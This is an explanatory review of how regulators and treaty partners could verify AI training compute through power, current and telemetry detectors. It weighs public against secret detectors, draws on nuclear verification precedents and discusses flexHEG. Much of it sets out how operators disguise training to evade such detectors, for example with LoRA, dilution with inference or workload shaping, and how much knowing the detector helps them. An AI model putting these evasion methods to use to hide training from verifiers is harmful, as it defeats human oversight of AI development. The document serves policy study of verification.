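# Public and private verification of AI training compute, and how each can be evaded

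## What is measured, and which parts can be public or secret?

Verification of AI training compute means establishing, from outside an organisation, whether its chips are training an AI model. For example, a company might run a data centre with a few thousand AI chips and declare that the site only serves a finished model to users, while a regulator suspects that some of the chips are training a new one. The regulator could meter the power supply, read the chips' internal counters, tap the cables between the chips, or ask for records of what the company trained. It would also need a rule, called the *detector*, that turns the resulting data into a verdict. The company is the *operator*, the party that runs the chips, and the regulator is the *verifier*, a role that a cloud provider or a treaty partner could also fill. If the company is allowed to read the detector, it can check that the regulator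 is not flagging it arbitrarily, but it can also work out how to avoid being flagged.

This case is only part of the verification problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates confirming that declared uses of AI chips are what the operator claims from ruling out undeclared uses. Undeclared work could happen in a data centre that the verifier knows about or in one it has never found, and a detector attached to a known site helps only with the first.

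### Training and inference

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides each training step into three phases. In the forward pass, the model computes predictions from a batch of data. In the backward pass, the chip computes which way to adjust each of the model's parameters to improve the predictions. The optimizer update then changes the parameters. Serving a model to users, called *inference*, needs only the forward pass and leaves the parameters unchanged.

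The extra phases of training leave physical traces. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes roughly three times the arithmetic of inference. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the optimizer update to be limited by the speed of the chip's memory rather than the speed of its arithmetic, so the chip should draw less power during that phase. When many chips train one model together, they also have to combine their results after each backward pass. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model this as a cycle of heavy computation and light communication that repeats about once a second, making the power draw of the whole building rise and fall with it.

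Training can still be hard to distinguish from other work. Inference has two parts, reading the prompt (*prefill*) and producing the answer piece by piece (*decode*), and prefill can work a chip about as hard as training does. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 deliberately awkward configurations of work that was not training, and 101 of them fell inside the training range on a standard measure of how much arithmetic a chip does per byte of memory traffic. A single reading of how busy a chip is therefore can't reliably identify training, so a usable detector has to use how the readings change over seconds or minutes.

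### Why the rules attach to training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, sets out the usual reasons for regulating training rather than use. The total compute used to train a model is a rough indicator of what the model can do. The largest runs occupy hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so they are hard to carry out without a visible physical and logistical footprint. After training, anyone with the model's weights can copy them without trace and run them on consumer hardware. Shavit concedes that the argument holds only as long as the most advanced models continue to need large-scale training, and it was disputed when he wrote whether they would.

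The best-known rule of this kind was the United States' Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). It required companies to report any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations, or more than $10^{23}$ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. These thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined others. Owners also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with network links above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of $10^{20}$ operations per second. At full theoretical capacity, such a cluster would reach the reporting threshold for models in $10^{26}/10^{20} = 10^{6}$ seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training uses less than the full capacity, so it would take longer. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive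 Orders and Actions*, 2025).

A training detector can show that a site trained something, but checking a limit on total operations also requires knowing how much computing the training used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses the problem of determining that amount for a verifier who trusts the power meter but cannot observe how many operations the machine performs per unit of energy.

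### From sensor to verdict

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a probe around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip, picks up the current, and a recorder samples it about 200,000 times a second. Software splits the recording into five-second windows of about a million samples each. From each window it computes 25 *features*, or summary quantities, such as how the current's fluctuations divide between fast and slow ones. All 25 depend only on the pattern of the current, not on how large it is.

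A set of fitted parameters, the detector's *weights*, then combines the features into one score. (These have nothing to do with the weights of the AI model on the chip.) In the simplest kind of detector the score is a weighted sum,

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k,$$

where each $x$ is a feature and each $w$ fixes how much that feature counts. Kimpson uses forests instead, as do Gargiulo and Kulp and also Rahman and Tajdari. A forest is a collection of some hundreds of decision trees, each of which puts a series of yes-or-no questions to the features, and the software pools their results. The weights of a forest are the questions and the cut-off values in them. Kimpson tries two kinds: a classifier, which he fits to labelled recordings of training and of permitted work, and a *signature check*, which he fits to permitted work alone and which flags anything that departs from it.

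A window is flagged when its score passes a *threshold*. Kimpson sets the threshold at the value that 5% of windows exceed in recordings of the operator's declared work. Honest work will produce some flags by chance, so an alarm starts only when three out of five consecutive windows are flagged. If the windows were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false flag, three or more out of five would be flagged about 0.12% of the time. In Kimpson's continuous monitor, however, successive windows start one second apart and share most of their data, so they aren't independent, and the rule protects against false alarms less than that figure suggests.

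*Telemetry*, the data a chip reports about itself, also feeds the same chain. Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. From each time window they compute 166 features, such as how long memory use takes to level off after a job begins. Their forest of 400 decision trees then estimates the probability that the chip is training, and the verifier chooses the threshold. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to set it low and accept more false alarms, and a cloud provider to set it high to avoid troubling legitimate customers.

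Shavit's proposal relies on training records. The chip's built-in software occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in its memory, and the operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. A verifier then checks whether retraining from the transcript would have produced the saved copy. This gives the operator no statistical score to tune against, although the operator might still try to fake the transcript.

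### What each part gives away

The verifier can open or close each link of the chain separately, and the links are not equally informative.

| Part | Who could see it | What it would tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and its specification | Usually both sides, since a clamp on a cable is hard to hide | The operator learns which physical quantity counts, and what is too brief or too faint to register |
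| Features | The verifier alone, or both | The operator learns which properties of its work matter |
| Weights | The verifier alone, or both | The operator learns how much each property matters and, if it also has the features, can score its own work |
| Threshold | The verifier alone, or both | The operator learns how low a score has to be to pass |
| Timing of checks | The verifier alone until the check takes place, or both if the schedule is fixed | The operator learns when, and on which chips, nobody is measuring |
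| Raw readings | The verifier, the operator, or a sealed device that releases only a verdict | The operator gets grounds to contest a verdict; the verifier may learn more about the operator's model than the check requires |

The detector's features, weights and threshold are most useful to an operator in combination. Knowing that the threshold is 0.5 does not help an operator who cannot compute a score. An operator who knows the features and weights but not the threshold can rank its disguises, but cannot tell which would pass. An operator who knows all three can test disguises repeatedly on unmonitored chips and bring only one that passes to the monitored site. The recordings the verifier used to fit the detector are nearly as revealing as the weights, because an operator who has them can fit a similar detector.

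The timing of measurements can stay secret even when everything else is public. The LessWrong post *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* assumes that rival states will demand to inspect the detector. It proposes that both sides know the metrics and the algorithm, while the measurement schedule and the random draws stay secret and the verifier can refresh them. In Shavit's proposal, inspectors also examine a random sample of chips. If a tenth of a large site's chips took part in a forbidden run, thirty chips drawn at random would include at least one of them about 96% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{30}$), however well the operator understood the method. Drawing such a chip exposes the run only if the chip still carries evidence of what it did, which is why Shavit wants it to keep a log.

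### Three things that "private" can mean

Writers on verification use "private" and its relatives for at least three different arrangements, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The terms "public" and "secret" may describe the detector, the measuring instrument or the operator's own information. In a *public detector*, the operator can read the features, weights and threshold, while in a *secret detector* the verifier withholds at least one of these. A *verifier-owned sensor* is an instrument outside the chip, such as a current probe or a power meter, that the verifier installs and controls. Its presence and maker can be public because its value depends on the operator being unable to alter the readings. *Confidential evidence* is data, model weights or training records that the verifier checks without reading them.

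A detector can be fully public even when only the verifier controls the instrument it relies on, as in the set-up of Kimpson and colleagues. The operator in that set-up knows the detector, its parameters, its threshold and the specification of the meter. However, the verifier owns the meter, and the operator can neither forge the random noise in its readings nor know what that noise will be.

Rahman and Tajdari also release their detector, but it relies on counters on the operator's own chip. The counters reveal no model weights or training data, so the operator's secrets are fairly safe. However, an operator who controls the software could return false readings unless the hardware prevents it, and Rahman and Tajdari assume that protection but do not provide it. They also consider a cloud provider that acts as verifier for customers who rent its chips. The same detector's readings are then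 much harder to forge, because the provider controls the host machine and the customer does not.

A sensor owned by the verifier can make confidentiality worse. Gargiulo and Kulp put a probe on the power cable, so they don't have to rely on telemetry that the operator could forge, and sample it ten million times a second. They note that other researchers have used similar physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and have reconstructed users' text by related means. A raw trace in the verifier's hands could therefore expose things that a counter read once a second would not. In Shavit's scheme, the method is public, the operator's chips do the logging under hardware protection, and the verifier receives hashes (short fingerprints that don't reveal the original) instead of the model or the data.

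A secret detector could use any of these instruments. A cloud provider might use counters on its own machines to flag customers by a rule it never discloses, without looking at anyone's data. That system would be "private" in all three senses, but a customer who wrongly lost an account would care mostly about the undisclosed rule.

### Error rates and tests

Suppose the regulator tests its detector on ten runs, two that it knows are training and eight that it knows are serving. The training runs score 0.70 and 0.40. Two of the serving runs score 0.75 and 0.45, and the other six score below 0.30.

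With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags one of the two training runs and one of the eight serving runs. Its *detection rate*, the share of training runs that it flags, is 50%. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of permitted runs that it flags as training, is 12.5%. If the regulator lowers the threshold to 0.35, the detection rate rises to 100% and the false-alarm rate to 25%. If it raises the threshold to 0.8, both fall to zero. *Accuracy*, the share of all runs that the detector classifies correctly, is 80% at all three thresholds, even at 0.8, where it flags nothing. The regulator can therefore learn little from accuracy alone about how much hidden training would get through.

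The false-alarm rate and the detection rate both need a unit, such as a window or a run. Kimpson and colleagues set their basic threshold at a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. A day contains 288 windows, so an innocent site would produce about three false flags a day. For a whole day of observation, they therefore also use a much stricter rate of 0.1% per run. The detection rate also depends on the unit, because a long run gives the detector many chances. Kimpson and colleagues count a window as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer step, and they exclude windows with only part of a step from the detection rate.

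A *white-box operator* knows the detector's internals. In the ten-run example, such an operator could compute both training scores in advance and see that the run at 0.40 would fall below the 0.5 threshold without disguise, while the run at 0.70 would need disguising. Kimpson and colleagues assume the operator knows the deployed version of the detector. Rahman and Tajdari let the operator study the detector from the fourth of five rounds and devise disguises against it, then refitted the detector and tested it again. Their results after the refit therefore apply to an operator who knows an earlier version. Such an operator is easier to defend against than one who knows the deployed version.

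In this refitting, called *hardening*, the verifier adds examples of disguised training to the recordings and fits the detector again. A hardened detector tends to do well on the disguises in its own examples, but that is weak evidence that it will catch a new one. The usual remedy is a *held-out strategy test*, in which researchers fit the detector on every kind of disguise but one and test it on the one they left out. Rahman and Tajdari do this for each of twenty families of disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp have four kinds, with 170 recordings of each. For each test, they fit the detector on 930 recordings of undisguised work and the 510 recordings of the other three kinds of disguise, then measure how much of the remaining kind it catches. In a separate test, they hold out AI models instead of disguises, to see whether a detector fitted on every kind of disguise still works on a model it was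 not fitted on.

The researchers thought of the held-out disguise themselves, so it may resemble the ones they used to refit the detector. Twenty families that share a few underlying ideas give less assurance than twenty unrelated ones would. The test by itself also doesn't cover an operator who adapts to the refitted detector. The disguise was fixed before the refit, but a real operator with access to the new version could keep adjusting.

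## Why would an operator or a rival state demand to inspect the detector?

Rahman and Tajdari call their white-box test, in which the operator knows the detector, a "disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the agency and stealing the detector. In their view, the regulator would be worse off only if the developer also swapped the detector for a rigged copy and tampered with the chips. The LessWrong post on white-box evasion, whose author had recently started working on compute verification, argues instead that between rival states nobody would need to steal the detector.

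Two states that distrust each other will accept only a detector that both can examine, so the state whose chips are being monitored receives the detector as a condition of the agreement. Its operators then know exactly how the detector works, and verifiers should treat such a "white-box" operator as the normal case. On this argument, secrecy can't protect against evasion, so protection has to come from physical traces of training that are hard to suppress.

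### What could be wrong with a closed device

A sealed monitoring device in a rival's data centre sits close to some of that country's most valuable information. It could send out some of that information along with its verdict, or contain a hidden command that stops the chips. The verifier could also set it to make false accusations, for example by adding a rule that raises an alarm on request.

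Testing the device would not rule this out. In *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, Tolk (2007) warns nuclear inspectors about "hidden switches", which let an adversary make equipment behave correctly in tests and give altered results in use. An operator has the same reason to fear a hidden switch in a detector that the verifier supplies. Even if a closed detector raised no alarm during a thousand honest jobs, the operator still would not know what it would do during a political crisis.

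Even a detector built in good faith makes mistakes, and the operator needs to be able to contest them. Suppose the verifier announces that a site spent six hours training a model. If the operator has the detector and the readings, it can recompute the score, find which features produced it and perhaps show that a declared inference job produces the same pattern. If the detector is secret, the operator can defend itself only by opening records it may want to keep confidential, and other members of the agreement would have to take one side's word.

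These fears don't all require the same disclosure. To rule out spying, the operator has to know what data leaves the device, and to rule out a remote off-switch, it has to examine the hardware and built-in software. Neither requires seeing the detector's weights. The operator needs to see the features, weights and threshold only if it fears a false accusation or wants to contest a verdict, but seeing them would also help it evade detection.

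### China and the H20

China publicly raised the fear of hidden controls on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and provide supporting documents. NVIDIA had designed the chip to comply with American export limits. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American experts who said NVIDIA had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips. The regulator also pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry tracking features. Two members of Congress had introduced a bill to require them, the Chip Security Act, in May. *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (Geopolitechs, 2025) explains that a summons is typically not a penalty under Chinese law.

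NVIDIA immediately denied that its chips gave anyone remote access or control. In early August, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., gave a longer reply in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies him as a former US government cybersecurity official. Reber argues that NVIDIA's chips do not have such features and should not, because hostile actors could exploit them too. He cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Outside researchers found fundamental flaws in it.

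The regulator relied on unnamed experts and NVIDIA answered with a denial, so outsiders had little to check. The episode is good evidence that a state will suspect a rival's hardware of hidden controls, even when the rival's legislature has only proposed them. It is weaker evidence that inspection would have satisfied China, because the regulator may also have had commercial or diplomatic aims. The summons came about two weeks after the American government lifted a block on H20 sales. The H20 is also a commercial product with no treaty detector in it, so the dispute provides no evidence about whether a state would insist on reading a detector's weights.

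The LessWrong post's author concedes that the expense of hiding won't deter someone who is willing to pay and wait, and suggests location checks, chip registries and kill switches for such cases. China accused NVIDIA of building something close to two of these, location checks and kill switches.

### One instrument that two rivals trust

Nuclear arms control specialists have worked on the problem of a shared instrument for much longer. Suppose a country, the *host*, declares that a sealed container holds part of a nuclear warhead. An inspector could confirm this by measuring the radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. An *information barrier* is a set of equipment and procedures that takes the measurement but releases only a limited result. Britain and Norway describe one in *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2010), a joint working paper. A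 detector records the energies of the gamma rays, and an electronic unit compares them with those of the declared material. The unit shows a green light if enough of the material is present and a red light otherwise, then deletes the data.

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains why both sides have to trust the same box. The host needs assurance that no secrets escape (certification), and the inspector needs assurance that the light shows the true result (authentication). But the barrier hides from the inspector nearly everything that could confirm that result. Either side can veto the design if it is dissatisfied, which would leave them without an instrument.

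MacArthur and colleagues therefore want the two sides to develop the instrument together. Neither side may include a "black box", meaning any element that the other does not fully understand, and the documentation should be complete enough for an independent party to build a copy. Tolk similarly requires that all source code be open to inspection.

Joint design doesn't settle who handles the instrument last. The host won't let an inspector carry away a device that has measured a warhead, and the inspector won't trust a device that the host has had to itself. MacArthur and colleagues propose that the host check several identical copies, and that the inspector then choose at random which copy to use and which to take home and examine.

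For example, suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector picks one at random to use and three others to take apart. If the host has tampered with all ten, the inspector is certain to find out. The host's best chance of getting a tampered copy used without being caught comes from tampering with two, and that chance is only about 13%. The chance that the inspector takes apart at least one of the two is about 53%. Random selection gives the inspector confidence in a copy that nobody can open after the visit.

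The calculation assumes that taking a copy apart would reveal the tampering. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) casts doubt on this for modern digital chips, because their smallest parts cannot yet be completely inspected physically, and proposes simpler analog circuits instead. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports that trusted electronic barriers had been difficult to build. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes another approach, in which the host supplies the hardware that handles the sensitive measurement and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it.

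Practical experience is limited too. Britain and Norway successfully tested two prototypes in a 2009 exercise, but they used a cobalt source in place of a warhead. The inspectors also did not authenticate the equipment that the host supplied. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography*, no state has yet attempted verified dismantlement under an arms control agreement with another party. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long experience inspecting civilian nuclear sites. In those inspections, the inspecting side usually designs and builds the instrument, but the host can check it.

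The nuclear precedent is a better argument for demanding openness than for assuming openness is harmless. An information barrier measures something close to what the treaty covers, which is whether a container holds a certain material. A host that knows the test can try to fake the result, but it has to reproduce the material's physical properties. A training detector measures side effects of training, so an operator who knows which ones the detector uses may be able to change them and keep training.

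### What flexHEG would open

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to AI chips. It proposes a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or *flexHEG*, which seals an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor can read all the data and instructions that pass between the AI chip and the outside world. It can then issue a signed statement, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number.

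An operator would have good reason to fear the detector if its design were secret, because it can see everything the AI chip sends and receives. Petrie and colleagues therefore want it to be "fully open source and auditable". They would prefer that a trusted third party inspect and report only its conclusions, but they doubt the major powers could agree on one. The detector is meant to replace that third party, so all of those powers need to be able to examine it.

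*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) turns this into three requirements. The device must contain no hidden means of surveillance or control, it must contain no deliberate flaws that would let insiders escape the rules, and third parties must be able to verify that it works as intended. The ban on deliberate flaws protects the verifier as much as the operator. A manufacturer that built the guarantee processor into the AI chip could publish the processor's design without revealing the rest of the chip.

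Publication would not remove every suspicion. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall speculation that the National Security Agency had planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, even though both were published. They suggest that rival states could design the device together and justify every choice to each other, or that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, with the device locking if the two gave different outputs. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they sampled one in a thousand and a manufacturer had included 1,000 compromised devices, they would have about a 63% chance of sampling at least one of them.

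The LessWrong post cites flexHEG as a step in the direction it recommends. But a guarantee processor with direct access to the work could count operations, whereas a power-based detector has to infer training from power use. Knowing how the processor counts would help an operator little unless they could also break the enclosure or find a flaw in the program. Openness therefore weakens a flexHEG less than it would weaken a statistical detector. However, flexHEG is still a proposal, and Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

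### How far the argument holds

Rival states might not need a shared device. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aims to remove the need for chips that both sides trust. Its design relies on repeating computations, cross-checking the results and physically monitoring the equipment. But the two sides would presumably still have to agree on what counts as a discrepancy, so this approach weakens the case for inspecting the hardware more than the case for inspecting the rule. Baker and colleagues' approach is closer to the nuclear model, using devices that both sides have vetted and small computing clusters that both can physically secure.

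The post's argument also depends on the operator being able to refuse. A state can refuse to sign an agreement, but a company can't refuse a domestic regulator so easily, and a customer who rents chips usually has to accept the provider's terms. A regulator or provider may therefore keep its detector secret, and in those cases Rahman and Tajdari's comparison with theft is reasonable. But they also present their results as support for proposals about international agreements, where the post's criticism applies.

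A verifier could let the operator's experts examine the detector without giving them a copy. In the UK–Norway exercise, the host handed out numbered notepads and reviewed the inspectors' notes before they left. The verifier could similarly let the experts read the weights in a guarded room. They couldn't copy out a forest of several hundred trees by hand, but they could remember which features mattered most. The operator also couldn't recompute a disputed score unless the verifier let its experts back in. This arrangement would therefore help the operator less than full disclosure would, both in evading detection and in defending itself.

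If the operator receives the detector under the agreement, it gets the deployed version and presumably each update. Rahman and Tajdari's white-box operator had only an earlier version, so the case they call a disaster gives the operator less access than the post's normal case.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The post's conclusion resembles a rule in cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if an enemy steals it. Security then depends on the key, a small piece of secret information that the users can easily change. By this standard, a detector is badly designed if its theft would be a disaster.

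Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy knows the method, but they don't have to publish it. A verifier can follow the principle by testing its detector against an operator who knows exactly how it works, and still keep the detector secret as an extra precaution.

The principle also does not guarantee that a detector will survive disclosure. A good cipher survives because the enemy still lacks the key. A statistical detector has no key, and keeping its weights secret does not protect it in the same way. Users choose a key at random, so knowing the method does not help an enemy guess it. Researchers fit a detector's weights to recordings of real work, so an operator with similar chips can make its own recordings and train a similar detector. Unlike a nearly correct key, which is useless, that copy is a fair guide to how the original will score a disguise.

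Replacing the weights is also slower than changing a key, because the verifier may need new recordings. The new detector will probably resemble the old one, since training still leaves much the same traces. A new random choice of when to measure, and on which chips, is closer to a real key. Without a secret like this, a disclosed detector works only if the operator can't easily change the traces it measures, and only experiments can show whether that is true.

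### Telling the partner or telling everyone

A verifier could give the detector to its treaty partner without giving it to anyone else. MacArthur and colleagues, for instance, have each side keep an identical reference copy of the jointly designed instrument. The LessWrong post proposes making the metrics and the algorithm public. Distrust between two states doesn't by itself justify this, because publication would also reveal the detector to operators who would otherwise never see it, such as cloud customers and states outside the agreement.

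The main argument for publishing the detector is that outsiders may find flaws and report them. The treaty partner has skilled experts and good reason to look for flaws, but if it plans to cheat it will keep any it finds secret, and even a compliant state might hold one in reserve. Independent researchers gain by publishing the flaws they find, as they did with the Clipper Chip. Rahman and Tajdari invite others to attack their detector for this reason, and Aarne and Petrie would give researchers randomly chosen flexHEG devices to attack. Publication would also let other governments judge an accusation for themselves.

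A published flaw helps every operator evade the detector until the verifier fixes it, though, and under an international agreement the fix might need the other side's approval. Outside testing is therefore safest before deployment, when no agreement yet depends on the detector. After that, the verifier could show new versions to selected researchers first and publish any flaws once it has fixed them. In either case, a lack of reported flaws is reassuring only if capable people have seriously tried to find them.

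## How much does an operator gain by knowing the detector?

Rahman and Tajdari built a training detector and, over five rounds, tried to fool it and repaired it. In the last round they let the operator read the detector, and that version caught as little as 6% of disguised training. They then refitted the detector, and the new version had a detection rate of 43%. Other researchers have since quoted the 43% as the detector's performance against an operator who knows how it works, although the operator had read only the version before the refit.

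### The recordings and the baseline

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres, in machines with up to eight chips. Of these runs, 867 were training, and the researchers disguised 421 of those. Another 352 were inference. The remaining 185 either did other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining, or left the chip idle. The runs took about 65 hours in total, so the average run lasted less than three minutes, whereas a large training run can last for months.

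Rahman and Tajdari also tried a method based on a plain weighted sum of the features. It was right 89.8% of the time, against 98.2% for the forest that scores the chip's nine counters. In deployment, they would use one forest to detect whether the chip is doing AI work and a second to determine whether that work is training. The second forest doesn't use the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed, because an operator could imitate them too easily.

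The researchers measured the 98.2% accuracy on 30-second windows from runs they had not used to fit the forest. The detection rate was 98.9% and the false-alarm rate was 3.06%, both apparently per window. A day contains 2,880 windows if they don't overlap, so a chip doing only permitted work would produce about 88 false flags a day. A verifier would need a higher threshold or a rule that requires repeated flags.

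Rahman and Tajdari present this as a test without an adversary, but it covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include at least 413 of the 421 disguised ones. The 98.2% therefore measures performance on a mixture of ordinary and disguised runs, and the forest had probably been trained on other runs with most of the same disguises.

The detector was also right at least 99.4% of the time when the researchers fitted it on eight of the chip models and tested it on the ninth. A verifier could therefore use one detector at many sites, but an operator who obtained it at one site could use it to prepare disguises for all of them.

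### Five rounds of disguise

In each round, the researchers devised new disguises aimed at the detector's weaknesses and then hardened the detector against them. They ended with 20 families of disguise. The ranges below run from the disguise the detector caught least often to the one it caught most often.

| Round | Kind of disguise | Caught by the previous version | Caught after a refit without this disguise | Caught after a refit with this disguise |
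|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how hard the chip works, and when | 6–96% | 59–100% | 100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% | 100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% | 100% |
| 4, one chip | Combining or restructuring earlier disguises | 83–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| 4, several chips | Spreading training across chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% | 100% |
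| 5 | Designing the disguise with the round-four detector in hand | 6–100% | 43–87% | 100% |

The last column shows that a forest can learn to recognise any of these disguises once it has examples. Rahman and Tajdari always had examples because they acted as both operator and verifier. A real operator won't give the verifier a recording labelled "training" after a disguise has worked, so the verifier has to invent the disguise itself or discover it some other way. The held-out strategy test, in the column before, better indicates what happens when the verifier has done neither.

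On that test, the detector's catch rate averaged 95.2% across the 18 families that the researchers designed without white-box access and 92.2% across all 20, with each family counted equally. The two white-box families average 65%, but they are a tenth of the total, so including them lowers the average by only three percentage points. The 92.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how well the detector would do against an operator who has read it.

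Gargiulo and Kulp give 98.2% as the average on the held-out test, including the white-box families. The figure in Rahman and Tajdari's original paper is 92.2%. Their wording may have caused the confusion, because in one passage they write of 98.2% accuracy "with leave-one-out adversarial robustness".

The detector did best on training spread across several chips, catching at least 99.6% in each of the four multi-chip families, even when the refit had left that family out. Rahman and Tajdari consider this the most relevant case, because large models need many chips, and training across chips produces communication that the operator must also hide. But none of the four families came from an operator who had read the detector. The tests also used at most eight chips in one machine, so they don't show what a white-box operator could do with a large cluster.

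### What the white-box round measured

At the start of the fifth round, the operator received the internals of the round-four detector and could run a copy to score its own disguises. The round-four detector then caught between 6% and 100% of the new disguises, depending on the strategy. The 6% figure matters more to the verifier, because an operator who can score its disguises in advance would never choose one that the detector always catches.

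Rahman and Tajdari then improved the detector by adding examples of the white-box disguises, two new features describing how memory use changes, and more recordings of ordinary inference with large models on data-centre chips. When the new version had examples of all the white-box disguises, it caught all of them. In the held-out test, it caught 87.4% of disguised full fine-tuning, which updates the whole model, and 42.6% of disguised LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters.

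The 43% thus applies to an operator with an outdated copy of the detector. The verifier had refitted the detector on other disguises, including the white-box kind that used full fine-tuning, and the operator had no chance to read the refitted version and adapt. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this in their conclusion, writing that the operator had the "previous classifier".

The 6% is closer to what would happen if a verifier published its detector and left it unchanged, but it is only a rough guide. It is the worst result from a small set of disguises, and a state with more time and staff might find better ones. However, the round-four detector lacked round five's improvements, and a verifier would presumably publish its best version. Rahman and Tajdari guess that an operator who knew their original, unhardened detector would reduce detection to between 0% and 20%, but they did not test this.

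Later papers have mostly dropped the distinction. Kimpson and colleagues write that accuracy falls to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads, but they don't say which version of the detector the operator knew. Kimpson describes the 43% as a result for a white-box strategy that the detector was not fitted to. This is correct, but a reader could still think that the operator knew the deployed version. A government that relied on the 43% when deciding whether to publish its detector could badly underestimate the risk.

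Rahman and Tajdari compute the 43% detection rate over the runs that used the disguise, but they do not make clear whether they score each window or each run as a whole. If they score each window, the detector would flag about 52 of the 120 windows in an hour of disguised training, against about four in an hour of permitted work, and a verifier could easily tell those apart. If they score each run, more than half of the disguised runs would finish without being flagged.

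The 43% is also an average over three variants of the LoRA disguise. The detector could average about the same by catching one variant every time and the other two only 14% of the time. An operator who happened to choose one of those two would then be caught much less often than the average. But an operator with an outdated copy of the detector could test the variants only against that old version, so its choice would be partly a guess.

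### Knowledge and disguise are hard to separate

Some of the drop to 43% may come from LoRA itself rather than from the operator's knowledge. LoRA changes few parameters, so it leaves a fainter trace than full fine-tuning. When Gargiulo and Kulp mixed LoRA with inference, their hardened detector caught only 48–88% of it in a held-out test, depending on the AI model, even though the operator did not have the detector. They used a current probe instead of telemetry, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and they raised their rate to at least 98% by adding a rule that looks for the optimizer update. Still, LoRA was the hardest disguise to detect in both studies, although the operator had read a detector in only one of them.

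The other families in Rahman and Tajdari's held-out tests support the same conclusion. The detector caught only 59.1% of training that kept the chip's workload low, even though this first-round disguise was designed without white-box access. It caught 87.4% of white-box full fine-tuning.

Dilution, where the operator mixes full training with inference, gives the experiment's closest comparison between evasion designed with and without white-box access to the detector. The detector caught 87.3% of the third-round version, designed without access, and 87.4% of the fifth-round version, designed with it. Going by these rates, reading the old detector gave the operator no lasting advantage once the verifier refitted it. But the two versions differed in other ways, and the refits may have used different sets of examples, so the similar rates could be a coincidence.

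Detection rates measured before the researchers refitted each detector suggest that knowing the detector helps the operator. At the start of the fourth round, the existing detector caught 83–100% of the new single-chip disguises. In the fifth round, after the operator had read the improved version, the lowest detection rate was 6%. White-box access is the obvious explanation, but disguised LoRA also first appeared in that round, and Rahman and Tajdari do not say which disguise produced the 6%.

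The operator in the earlier rounds already had some knowledge of the detector, because Rahman and Tajdari had built it themselves and aimed each set of disguises at its known weaknesses. The results from those rounds may therefore overstate what an outsider could achieve and understate the gain from full access.

### Publishing the old version and deploying a new one

A verifier could try to keep every operator in the position of the one in the 43% result by publishing each version of the detector only when replacing it. Outside researchers could then study the retired version, and operators could check how the verifier had judged them, but no operator would have read the version in use.

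The fifth round comes closest to testing this arrangement. After the refit, the detector caught 43% of one white-box family and 87% of the other, whereas the old version had caught as little as 6% of one disguise. However, the refit used new features and new recordings as well as new weights. An update that fits the same features to much the same recordings would probably change fewer verdicts, so an old disguise would be more likely to pass.

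The verifier would also have to keep inventing disguises to supply new examples for each refit, and do so faster than operators could adapt to the last published version. Nobody has measured how long operators take to adapt.

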